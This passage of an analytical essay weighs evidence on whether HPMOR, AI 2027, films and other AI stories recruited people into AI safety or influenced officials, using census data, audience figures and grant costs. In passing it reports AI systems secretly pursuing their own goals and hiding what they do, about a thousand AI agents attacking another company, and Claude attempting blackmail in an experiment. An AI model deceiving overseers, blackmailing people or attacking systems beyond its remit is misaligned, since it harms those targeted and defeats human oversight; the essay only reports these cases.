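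The figure for the newest members is less reliable. In the 2024 census, Screwtape found eight HPMOR referrals, or 19%, among 42 people counted as having joined within the past year. But only 26 people said they were that new, so the 42 probably include some who left the question blank. Even if all 42 were new, a sample this small is compatible with a true share from about 10% to 33%.

The fall from 28.5% to 21.9% between the two censuses may not mean much either. Screwtape promoted the 2023 census in several places, including chat servers and a podcast, but did less in 2024 and got half as many responses. More than half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier census, compared with fewer than a third in 2023. Participation has always been erratic. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 3,083 people took part in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. Respondents are also unusually keen. In 2024,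 41% said they had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, which run to thousands of pages.

A larger problem is that joining LessWrong is different from entering AI safety. Asked in 2024 whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, 24% of respondents said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. About 15% worked or studied in AI. Another question found that 13% had found a job or an employee through LessWrong, but the census had no question about whether the job involved safety. A reader who joined LessWrong because of the fiction counts as a success in the table but may never have given AI much thought.

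In years when the census let people choose fiction other than HPMOR as their route to the site, only about 1% did. Screwtape can think of plenty of good rationalist fiction, including *Friendship Is Optimal*, and has wondered why none of it brings people in. HPMOR may have done better because it became famous among Harry Potter fans who had no prior interest in rationality, or because Yudkowsky told readers about the site and published the novel under the pen name Less Wrong. Screwtape suspects that the book has already reached most of the people that Harry Potter fan fiction can reach, and that a musical or a popular game might do more than another novel of the same kind. That is speculation, but the 1% figure is a reason to doubt that writing another book would repeat Yudkowsky's success.

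### What the novel's recruits were like

Gwern Branwen, the essayist who later wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, wondered whether HPMOR had been a waste of time as a way of building the community. Gwern used data from the 2012 census, taken while Yudkowsky was still writing the novel, to compare the people it had brought to LessWrong with everyone else. Those who came through the novel were younger (24.5 on average, against 28.7) and more likely to be students (52% against 37%). As one would expect of students, they also earned less, about $34,000 a year against $54,000. Gwern reported no difference in IQ, and joked that Yudkowsky was successfully corrupting the youth, who had yet to contribute much.

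The code that Gwern posted for the IQ comparison could not have produced the output shown below it. It stores the HPMOR recruits and then everybody else under the same name, which erases the recruits, so it compares the second group with itself. That would give two identical averages, but the output gives 139.1 and 138.1, so it must have come from a different version. When another user asked about this, Gwern explained that the original code used two names and that a search-and-replace had gone wrong.

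So the comparison was probably sound, although the evidence is weaker than "no difference" suggests. The one-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 4.6, so the recruits could have averaged a few points higher or lower than the others. The scores were also self-reported, and most people didn't give one. An online test that more people had taken produced averages of 125.6 and 125.8 for the two groups.

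The missing group names cast more doubt on Gwern's claim that the recruits contributed less. LessWrong users earn "karma" when others vote for what they write, and Gwern wrote that the HPMOR recruits had earned less of it per month on the site. The output gives a higher average for the first group than for the second but doesn't name the groups. In the tests of age and student status, the first group was the recruits. If Gwern kept the same order for karma, the recruits earned more per month, the opposite of what Gwern wrote. Somebody would have to rerun the analysis to find out.

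Another user looked at how well the recruits reasoned, which is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted the novel to achieve. The 2012 census had four questions that tested for common errors, such as expecting a small sample to be as reliable as a large one. HPMOR recruits got 64% right, people who had been involved since before LessWrong existed got 74%, and everyone else got 66%. The recruits did slightly better than everyone else on the sample size question (85% against 81%) and worse on one about being swayed by an irrelevant option (41% against 49%).

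These scores show that the novel attracted people who reasoned about as well as other newcomers. The scores don't show whether the novel taught its readers anything, because nobody tested them before they read it. Many of the other newcomers had probably read it too, after finding the site another way, which would hide any benefit.

The 2024 census tested respondents for the conjunction fallacy, splitting them by whether they were born on an odd or even date. One half estimated separately the chances of a forecast about Donald Trump's tariffs and a forecast about government cuts, averaging 36% and 23%. The other half estimated the chance that both would come true, averaging 26%. Both can't be more likely than the cuts alone, so this community may have committed a fallacy it often discusses. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Screwtape didn't report the recruits' answers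 separately.

### Friends, careers advice and one novel

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, ran a more detailed survey between September and November 2020. It invited people whom its staff and advisers expected to do a lot of good. Most of them were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-term future by preventing disasters such as an AI catastrophe. At most 217 people answered any one question.

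Eli Rose, who ran the survey, asked respondents to describe in their own words how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality and Bostrom's arguments about human extinction. He read each answer and gave it up to three tags, though about 85% needed only one. The most common tag was personal contact, such as a friend, partner or relative. Open Philanthropy reports that a somewhat larger share of its respondents came through LessWrong and HPMOR than in that year's general survey of effective altruists.

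If a person's friend had only mentioned HPMOR in passing, and the person then read all of it and began spending time on LessWrong, Rose credited the book. He credited the friend only if the friend had contributed a lot more than that. He reasoned that anybody could have recommended HPMOR, but no other book could have replaced it. He admits that this distinction may be ill-advised and that he may have applied it inconsistently.

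The rule noticeably changes the results. Another person played some part in 36% of first contacts, but Rose's stricter tag covers about ten percentage points fewer. In some of the cases the tag leaves out, a book or essay was credited with an introduction that would not have happened without a friend. Neither way of counting is wrong, since the reader needed both the friend and the text. But a writer who reads these results as evidence of what a book can do alone will overestimate its effect.

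Rose also asked respondents what had helped them most, which they may have encountered long after they first heard of the ideas. They rated 34 influences he had listed, including organisations, written works and discussion groups, on a scale from hindering them a lot to helping them a lot. Yudkowsky's works were among the seven influences that did well on several measures, along with those of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. The summary groups Yudkowsky's works together, so it doesn't separate the novel from his essays. Written works of all kinds received 20–30% of the credit and organisations 60–70%. The share for written works fell to 15% on another measure that also counted conversations with particular people.

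Open Philanthropy published only the top ten influences on each measure because it feared that a public list of the low scorers would harm their reputations more than the evidence justified. That is understandable, but it leaves outsiders with a list of successes. The same problem arises with the famous novels and films that people credit with changing history. The published results are also rough. Some respondents' answers counted for more than others', and OpenAI did much better in the weighted results because its employees tended to get high weights and to rate their own employer well. Open Philanthropy advised readers to ignore its own high ranking, since respondents knew who would see their answers.

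The survey didn't include people who had left or never joined. This matters for HPMOR because organisations and works connected with rationalism drew negative ratings more often than the rest, even from people who had stayed. Some readers find Yudkowsky's Harry insufferable, and a few of them may have avoided AI safety as a result, though nobody has counted them.

The general survey of effective altruists is larger and more recent, and few of its respondents named HPMOR. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 17.9% of respondents first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 15.8% from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. In that last group, 111 people named a book. Five of them named HPMOR, while 33 named *Doing Good Better*, a non-fiction introduction to effective altruism by the philosopher William MacAskill. The true number for HPMOR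 is higher, because some people who had read it chose LessWrong instead. But the share of respondents who came to the movement through LessWrong fell from 39.1% in 2014 to less than 10% in 2024.

This doesn't contradict the LessWrong census, because effective altruism also includes people who work on global poverty and animal welfare, whom HPMOR is unlikely to reach. Judging the novel's importance to AI safety from either survey alone would be equally misleading. Respondents to the Open Philanthropy survey were closer to AI safety than those in the other two, and more of them cited personal contact than HPMOR.

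The surveys are also better at reaching people who came through well-known channels. When the Effective Altruism Survey excluded everyone who had found the questionnaire through Siskind's blog, the share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through that blog fell from 8.4% to 4.6%. Most people found the LessWrong census on LessWrong, so it is likely to miss people who read HPMOR and took up AI safety but never became regulars on the site.

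### Readers who joined and readers who didn't

The 28.5% figure is the proportion of members who credit the book with bringing them, not the proportion of the book's readers who became members. A writer or funder would need the second figure to guess what another book might do, but no survey of members can provide it.

Suppose, with invented totals, that 500,000 people have read HPMOR and LessWrong has 10,000 members, 28.5% of whom came through the book. That makes 2,850 recruits, or 0.57% of readers. If two million people had read the book instead, the referral share would still be 28.5%, but only 0.14% of readers would have joined. Screwtape once went on a date with a woman who had read HPMOR and had no interest in LessWrong. On either set of figures, she is more typical of the book's readers than the people in the census are, because over 99% of readers never joined.

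A high referral share can also obscure a low conversion rate. If an essay had only 20,000 readers and brought in 500 of the same 10,000 members, its referral share would be 5%, near the bottom of the table. But 2.5% of its readers would have joined, more than four times the novel's rate. Whether the essay would also be more useful depends on whether another 480,000 people could be persuaded to read it and would join at the same rate.

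Counterfactual entrants are people who joined but would not have done so without the book. Someone willing to read 660,000 words about scientific method might well have found LessWrong through a search engine or a blog a few years later. Rose noticed that 13 of his 217 respondents had found two sets of related ideas independently, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, before learning that they were connected. He hadn't asked about this, so he thinks the real number is much higher. Most of these people would presumably have joined even if they had found only one of the two.

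If 1,500 of the 2,850 imaginary recruits would have come anyway, the book added 1,350 members. If 24% of those joined the AI alignment community, as in the 2024 census, the book brought in about 320 people, or one for every 1,560 readers. That could be an excellent result for a small field, though it would be terrible for an advertisement, particularly since the readers who never joined got a free novel that many of them enjoyed. But the estimate depends almost entirely on the invented numbers. If nine in ten recruits would have come anyway, it falls to about 70 people.

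HPMOR may have reached people whom other routes would have missed, since many of its readers were looking for Harry Potter stories and its recruits were about four years younger than other members. But the age gap could also mean that the novel brought people in early without changing whether they came, because younger people have had less time to find the site by other means. Arriving early can still matter. Respondents to the Open Philanthropy survey first heard of these ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been better for them.

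Even a person's own account of what brought them in is only a partial guide. Respondents to the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey chose, on average, nearly four things that had been important in getting them involved. In the Open Philanthropy survey, about half of the factors that people considered most important in their lives had no clear link to effective altruism. These included their mothers and a naturally open mind. A novel can be the first step for someone who was influenced more by their upbringing, friends and later reading. Ten years later, that person may also be more likely to mention the novel than a search engine, because it makes a better story.

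### Where the public gets its picture of AI

These surveys cover a few thousand people who already cared enough to get involved. Most of the public encounters fiction about AI through films and television, and few people have heard of LessWrong. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed public opinion and concluded that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI, according to Scientific American. The magazine gives no figures, so it's unclear how much entertainment matters compared with the news or with using a chatbot at work. Any such survey also has to account for the possibility that people who are already anxious about machines choose to watch different films.

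The same article describes MIT Media Lab research on how people's expectations of a chatbot affect their interactions with it. Users who expected the chatbot to be manipulative treated it with hostility, and it then behaved more as they had expected. If those expectations come from films, then films influence how people treat the AI systems they use, as well as what they tell pollsters.

Films about dangerous AI influence people differently from HPMOR. A film can give millions of people a vague picture of the danger without leading any of them to study it. HPMOR barely mentions AI, but it led a few of its readers to LessWrong, where AI is one of the main topics. These readers are so rare that a survey of the public would miss the novel's effect. Surveying LessWrong users instead would not reveal the effect of films, because almost everyone has seen one about dangerous AI.

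## Audience figures and reports of influence on officials

Readership figures for HPMOR and sales figures for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are hard to find. Website visits would not show how many people read HPMOR, because someone who followed the novel online as it came out could have visited more than a hundred times, while someone who downloaded a copy might have visited once. A sales figure for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would include unopened copies and count a library copy once, however many people borrowed it.

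About 1.2 million people had played *Universal Paperclips* roughly five months after its release, according to *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018). The number comes from the game's developer and presumably includes people who quit after a few clicks. Grouvee's page for the game lists 9.2 hours to finish the main game but 8.8 hours to complete everything in it, so its figures are rough. Players who stop before the AI turns on humanity learn very little about alignment.

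*AI 2027* had a similar number of visitors in less time. A few weeks after publishing it in April 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview about it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Some viewers probably came for the interviewees. Scott Siskind, who co-wrote the scenario under his pen name Scott Alexander, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Daniel Kokotajlo. He compared himself to a concerned Hollywood actor appearing beside an expert on famine.

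Most visitors can't have read much of the scenario. Similarweb (2025), which estimates web traffic from outside, put the average visit in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 660 words of a 71-page document. A small group may have read for an hour while many others left at once. Similarweb also estimated that 49% of visits ended after a single page, but most of the scenario is on one page, so these visits may include some careful readers.

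By their headline figures, the game and the scenario reached audiences of about the same size, but people probably spent far more time on the game. A million visits of 2 minutes 45 seconds to the scenario add up to about 46,000 hours. If one in twenty of the game's players finished it, taking nine hours each, they alone spent 540,000 hours. However, players spent many of those hours waiting for numbers to rise, and a reader can learn more about AI from an hour with *AI 2027* than from an hour of the game.

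View counts for videos that retell the scenario, such as *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* from 80,000 Hours, have the same problem, because they don't show how much of a video people watched. Press mentions are an even worse guide to readership. Several Chinese articles gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

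A work with a small audience could still matter if an influential official saw it. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that day that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

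Reed described a president who was already worried, but other outlets gave the film a larger role. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning* made a stronger claim in its headline but quoted the same remark.

The White House had been working on AI policy long before the film opened. Most of the dates below come from *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed.

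| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Reed gives a new adviser a handwritten list of technology problems to work on. The last item is AI. |
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". |
| Spring 2023 | Three outside experts warn Reed about AI that can exploit flaws in software and clone voices. |
| May 2023 | Officials ask the heads of four AI companies to propose rules within a month. |
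| 12 July 2023 | The film opens in American cinemas. |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary commitments by AI companies, including outside testing. |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order, which builds on those commitments. |

The film made a difference only if Biden asked for something after watching it, or approved something he would otherwise have refused or delayed. The order's rule on sharing test results is closest to the film's plot, but companies had already promised outside testing nine days after the film opened. Boak and O'Brien give a different reason for his interest in labelling AI-generated material. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of speech.

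The film might have made Biden more patient with the subject. His final meeting on the order was supposed to take 30 minutes and took 70. But in June, before the film came out, he had already told a group of campaigners to take as long as they needed. Kaplan traced the effect of *WarGames* through a question Reagan asked a general, but nobody seems to have reported a similar question from Biden.

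### Vice President Vance and "the paper"

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, on Douthat's podcast, that he "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Vance didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, since Douthat's previous guest had been Kokotajlo.

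Vance also said he was worried, though mostly about things other than the main danger in *AI 2027*, which is that AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. He had just listed teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, bank accounts that nobody can keep secure, and AI interfering with communications in space. He was fairly optimistic about jobs, and expected truck drivers to work better hours rather than lose their work. Later reports simplified this. In July 2026, tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian article based partly on the Washington Post, presented him as having read the scenario and being seriously worried by it all.

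Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. On LessWrong, one commenter called *AI 2027* a complete failure because Vance had read it and come away thinking about beating China. Another considered it a great success that a vice president had discussed a pause without dismissing it, and pointed out that Washington was preoccupied with China long before the scenario came out.

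The second reader is right that *AI 2027* didn't create the "competition" frame, but Vance's answer is weak evidence of success, because Douthat raised the idea of a pause. Vance had also already settled on his policy. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, reported that he warned in Paris that February, two months before the scenario appeared, that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

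Showing that the scenario influenced policy would require evidence that Vance later argued for a precaution he would otherwise have opposed. He may have done so in private, but the only action he suggested in the interview was for Pope Leo to provide moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government wasn't equipped to do. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he was still uneasy in September 2026, in contrast to the administration's support for deregulation. But his unease was about treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it, which is closer to the worry about chatbots he described in 2025 than to anything in *AI 2027*.

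### A market scare and a Senate hearing

Officials responded much faster to a story in February 2026. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI replaces so many office workers that unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38% (Fortune, 2026).

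The next day the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the memo to the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, but warns that it's always hard to know why markets move on a particular day.

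Officials commented publicly on the memo. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed it as "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. On the Tuesday, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said it overstated the effect on jobs. But the Federal Reserve was already considering the subject. Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) reports that another governor, Lisa Cook, said the Fed already included AI in its forecasts. A third, Michael Barr, had described three AI scenarios of his own five days before the memo appeared. Gioino's *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (2026) reports that one of them included a large population of "unemployable" workers.

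The memo therefore prompted officials to comment on a subject that was not new to them. Their public remarks suggest that it did not influence policy by leading any of them to change a forecast or bring forward a plan. It also reached them by an unusual route, because investors' alarm forced them to respond whether or not the story had alarmed them personally.

The other case is Kokotajlo's own testimony on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In the testimony, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he asked for much more openness from AI companies and for less computing power to go into automating AI research. *AI 2027* had made him well known, which may have helped get him invited. But he had also worked on forecasting at OpenAI, and Hawley had a more urgent reason to want witnesses, since he had already opened an investigation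 into OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*.

Kokotajlo didn't mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute talk. Instead, he described a real incident in which about a thousand AI agents attacked another company. He did refer to one work of fiction, *Jurassic Park*, when he complained that outside investigators had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents. He compared this to investigating a death at the park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

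### Why officials may take a scenario more seriously than a novel

Vance could say in an interview that he had read a "paper", but he might have hesitated to say that a novel had affected his views on AI, given how much the press joked about Biden and Tom Cruise. A scenario gives officials something respectable to cite when they have to justify their decisions to others.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says its goal is "predictive accuracy" and reports drawing on trends, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes. It was published with supporting research that an official's staff can check. A novelist has no comparable track record to offer, and Harms's *Red Heart* would be no worse as a novel if none of its events happened.

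Government officials also work with documents like this. Barr's speech is one example, and military planners have used war games for much longer. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, publishes AI scenarios to help people with decisions they face now, including one in which progress stalls. A dated scenario that gives roles to a president, his advisers and a rival government lets officials find their own jobs in it and ask what they would do. A novel narrated by a robot may give a better sense of an alien mind, but officials have to work out for themselves how it relates to practical decisions such as next year's budget.

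Scenarios can also help test a policy. In a Lawfare podcast with Kokotajlo, the host describes "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a proposal would work in practice. Someone proposing a treaty, for example, has to say who inspects the data centres and what happens when an inspector finds a violation.

These are plausible reasons, but nobody seems to have tested them by giving officials a scenario and a novel and comparing the results. Reagan's response to *The Day After* shows that a film can affect a president, and politicians also use films to get attention. The blogger thezvi reports in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that at a House hearing in 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. Another member, Neal Dunn, drew on research instead, questioning a witness about Anthropic's experiment in which Claude attempted blackmail.

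Respectability is also easy to lose. Yared dismissed the Citrini memo in two words. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian.

### Judged by its dates

People tend to remember a vivid scenario as a prediction and judge it by whether events happen on time. The title *AI 2027* made this almost inevitable. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published later estimates, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, as if a scheduled event had been postponed. The new estimates put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3.

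Kokotajlo replied that his group's estimates were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, and had since moved a little later. In November 2025 the group had added a note to the website explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that the event happens after 2027.

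The reply is accurate, and a footnote on the original front page had made the same point, but it is only a partial defence. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess and chose the title, so readers were entitled to check the dates. Most visitors stayed less than three minutes and probably never saw the footnote. The opening of the Citrini memo described it as "a scenario, not a prediction" (OODA Loop, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*), but this didn't prevent alarm either.

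Judging a scenario by one date can also mislead people in the opposite direction. Someone who remembered only the January 2026 headlines would think that Kokotajlo no longer expected anything dramatic soon, but by September he was telling senators that companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. It would be fairer to judge *AI 2027* by its individual claims, such as whether AI systems would take over most of the coding at leading companies and whether they would hide what they were doing, but few readers will do this because it takes more work than checking a date.

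The group labelled its next scenario more clearly. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is subtitled "Plan A" and describes its scenario as a recommendation and "*not* a prediction". According to tportal, Kokotajlo expects that an American president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate by then. This is a more realistic route to influence than hoping a president will read the scenario and change course, because it depends on advisers having a plan ready when events create demand for one. But the new title still contains a date, and people who see only the title could easily take 2040 as the year the group expects superintelligence. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted to delay it.

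## Who pays for this work and what it costs

Some people who make stories, games and videos about AI get money from contests, foundations, customers or fans, but many get none. The source of the money influences what they make, because contest judges, grantmakers and paying readers want different things and pay at different stages.

### Prizes, grants and sales

A prize pays for finished work. Nick, who made the browser game *The Choice Before Us*, had wanted to make an incremental game for a while but didn't get around to it until the Future of Life Institute announced its Keep The Future Human contest in 2025. The contest was built around an essay, which Nick urges his players to read. His game ends well only if the player builds limited "Tool AI", an idea he took from the contest's theme. A contest like this gives people a deadline, but it also favours entrants who agree with the sponsor.

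Prizes look cheap to the sponsor because it doesn't pay the entrants who lose. An earlier contest at the institute gave its $20,000 grand prize to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about television writers trying to make a superintelligent AI their villain. The film has had about 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 4.6 million minutes on it, or 228 minutes per dollar of the prize. But the prize may not have covered Shepherd's costs, and this figure leaves out the losing entrants' work. If 50 entrants each put in work worth $4,000, to use invented figures, the contest took $200,000 worth of work, and the film was watched for 23 minutes per dollar. Contests also suit short works better than long ones, since few people would write a novel for a one-in-fifty chance of being paid.

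A grant pays in advance, so it can support work that takes years and a team. The largest example is Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about AI and reasoning. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Chen and Abramovitch, 2025) gives the channel's own figure of $4,395,132 for its grants. Open Philanthropy gave at least $2.8 million of this, and $400,000 came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Grants can also be small, like Siskind's $5,000 for machine-written novels about kind AIs. An applicant has to convince a few specialists that the work will be good, and the specialists' tastes may be quite different from the audience's.

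When fiction and games are sold commercially, customers pay for the work, and they buy only what they expect to enjoy. Harms released his novel *Red Heart* with an essay arguing that the world is ready for a great story about AI that teaches as much as it entertains. He fears that the next big hit will instead be about hippy robots who shut down their factories and wander off into the woods, and customers could easily prefer that story. A commenter on his essay pointed out that writing a fun adventure is hard, and that writing one that also teaches endocrinology is much harder.

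Advertising brings in little unless the audience is huge. One maker of YouTube videos about AI safety earned about $4 per thousand views on a ten-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one. At those rates, *Writing Doom* would have made between $2,000 and $3,500. Sponsors can pay much more. *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast about AI, has taken in about $500,000, while Chen and Abramovitch put its costs at $750,000 over two years.

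Other works depend on people who don't expect to be paid. A hobbyist needs spare time, the right skills and another income, and can stop whenever the project becomes tedious, which is one reason so many games about AI remain prototypes. HPMOR has had more help from volunteers than any other work in the field. Yudkowsky couldn't sell a novel set in J. K. Rowling's world, so readers get it free online, and fans have recorded the whole book as a podcast without pay. Printed copies also have to be given away, and two groups have given them to young mathematicians and scientists. People often confuse the two projects.

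### The 2019 grant for olympiad winners

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from effective altruists, announced a $28,000 grant to Mikhail Yagudin. He planned to give printed copies of HPMOR to about 650 students who won prizes at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each set had four hardback volumes and about 2,000 pages. Yagudin budgeted up to $43 a set but later expected to pay $34 to $40 for the first batch.

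Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, supported the grant partly because he thought the novel taught habits of judgement that even olympiad winners lack. He had taken part in camps that tried to teach such students those habits, and readers inspired by the book could go on to attend them. He also expected mathematical talent to help with the technical problems of alignment, and thought a few exceptional people produce most intellectual progress. Another participant in the discussion supported this last point by citing Agarwal and Gaule (2018), who found that olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten American programmes.

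This supports the choice of audience but does not show that the book would affect them. The grant's main critic objected that effective altruists say they follow evidence, yet the fund had none that HPMOR would lead anyone to work on the long-term future. The critic also argued that Olympiad winners already reason well, and that if the aim was to interest them in effective altruism, several non-fiction books explain it directly and cost far less than $43, while a talk by Peter Singer is free. Terzic agreed that the fund could reach the same students more cheaply with something more relevant, and saw a serious risk to the fund's reputation. People outside the movement did ridicule the grant.

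Habryka and other defenders replied that the olympiad organisers had read HPMOR, liked it, and were willing to hand it out as a prize. The organisers would probably have refused a book that seemed meant to recruit their students. Some defenders thought that recruiting teenagers to a movement would be wrong in any case, and wanted the students to think well and independently. Habryka also rejected the demand for public evidence. He thought a grantmaker should fund whatever seems most effective, even if its reasons are hard to communicate, and then explain those reasons as fully as possible.

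The reply about the organisers is a good answer to anyone who would have sent a different book, but it doesn't show that the fund should have spent the money on books at all. Habryka's wider argument is reasonable for a fund that takes risks, but accepting it makes checking the results afterwards more important, because donors have little else to judge by.

Sceptics also worried that a 2,000-page gift would put students off, and suggested printing only the opening chapters or splitting the novel into six volumes so that the first looked manageable. One defender had lent his full set to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the novel if he had sent a link or lent only the beginning. He had also given away short booklets, with less success. His sample is tiny, but nobody else in the discussion offered as much evidence.

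The 2020 olympiad took place online because of the pandemic, so most of the prize-giving could not happen as planned. Nobody seems to have published how many students received the books, how many read them, or what those readers did next.

### The crowdfunded Russian printing

Mikhail Samin's project had no connection with the grant and used no money from effective altruist funds. He ran a crowdfunding campaign for a Russian translation of HPMOR and printed 21,000 sets, or about 61,000 hardback books. He had promised to spend at least as much on books and delivery as the campaign raised. About 11,000 sets went to backers, and he looked for useful ways to give away the rest.

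In December 2022 Samin began sending the sets to winners of Russian and international olympiads in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. Delivery cost about $5 a set within Russia and $40 to $100 abroad. More than 2,000 further sets went to public libraries that asked for them. When the crowdfunded money ran out, Samin's group spent 2.2 million roubles of its own, partly on copies of two non-fiction books about AI and other catastrophic risks, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*.

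Samin planned that after the students read the novel, they would get emails about careers that help with major problems, read about particular causes and gradually become involved. He had intended to wait for a translated careers guide and send it with the books. But Russia passed a law against mentioning LGBT people in books, and he hurried to distribute the novel in case the law applied to it.

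The rest of the plan mostly didn't happen. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) reported that he could email 1,500 students and former students who had received the novel, more than 60 of them medallists at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. The only follow-up had been a message to some who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and a couple became fellows. Samin had no time to do more, and neither did anyone else in the Russian-speaking effective altruism community. He thought most Russian-speaking researchers who understood the risks from AI would do more good by contacting these students than by continuing their research.

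One reader attacked Samin for wasting the $28,000 grant, which he had never received, and assumed that most of the students had ignored the book or read it only for fun. Samin answered that every recipient had asked for a copy, some after reading the novel online. Their requests make it much more likely that they read the book, but less likely that the gift changed anything, since those who had already finished the novel had received most of the benefit.

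One medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad saw little value in the audience or the book, while another said that reading HPMOR ten years earlier was part of the reason he had entered AI safety. Samin believes that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works in the field came to it through the novel. If he is right, the book has mattered a great deal to a small group, but his claim, like the LessWrong census, leaves out the readers who didn't join.

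In May 2026 the project announced in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* that more than half of respondents had rated the books 10 out of 10. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents, all of whom had asked for the books and then chosen to rate them. Someone who gave up early would have little reason to respond. If, for example, 200 of the 1,500 winners replied and 110 of them gave full marks, that would be 55% of the replies but only 7% of the recipients. The true share could be much higher, since people who loved the books may not all have responded either.

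Recipients' ratings of HPMOR measure only how much they liked the novel, and a reader can love it without changing any beliefs about AI. The same announcement included a request for ideas about what to do with "these very capable people", more than a year after Samin had first asked. About 5,500 sets were left, and the group was still paying to send them out.

### Minutes of video per dollar

Funders of fiction have published almost nothing on what they get for their money. The closest attempt is about YouTube. Chen runs Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, and Abramovitch is one of the people who choose grants there. They wanted a measure that would let donors compare AI safety projects in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities, and began with videos because views are easy to count. Chen and Abramovitch define the output of a channel as

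quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × Q<sub>a</sub> × Q<sub>f</sub> × Q<sub>m</sub>

and divide this by the channel's cost, including the value of unpaid work and minus any income from advertising or sponsors. Where a channel didn't supply its own figures, they generally assumed that viewers watched a third of each video.

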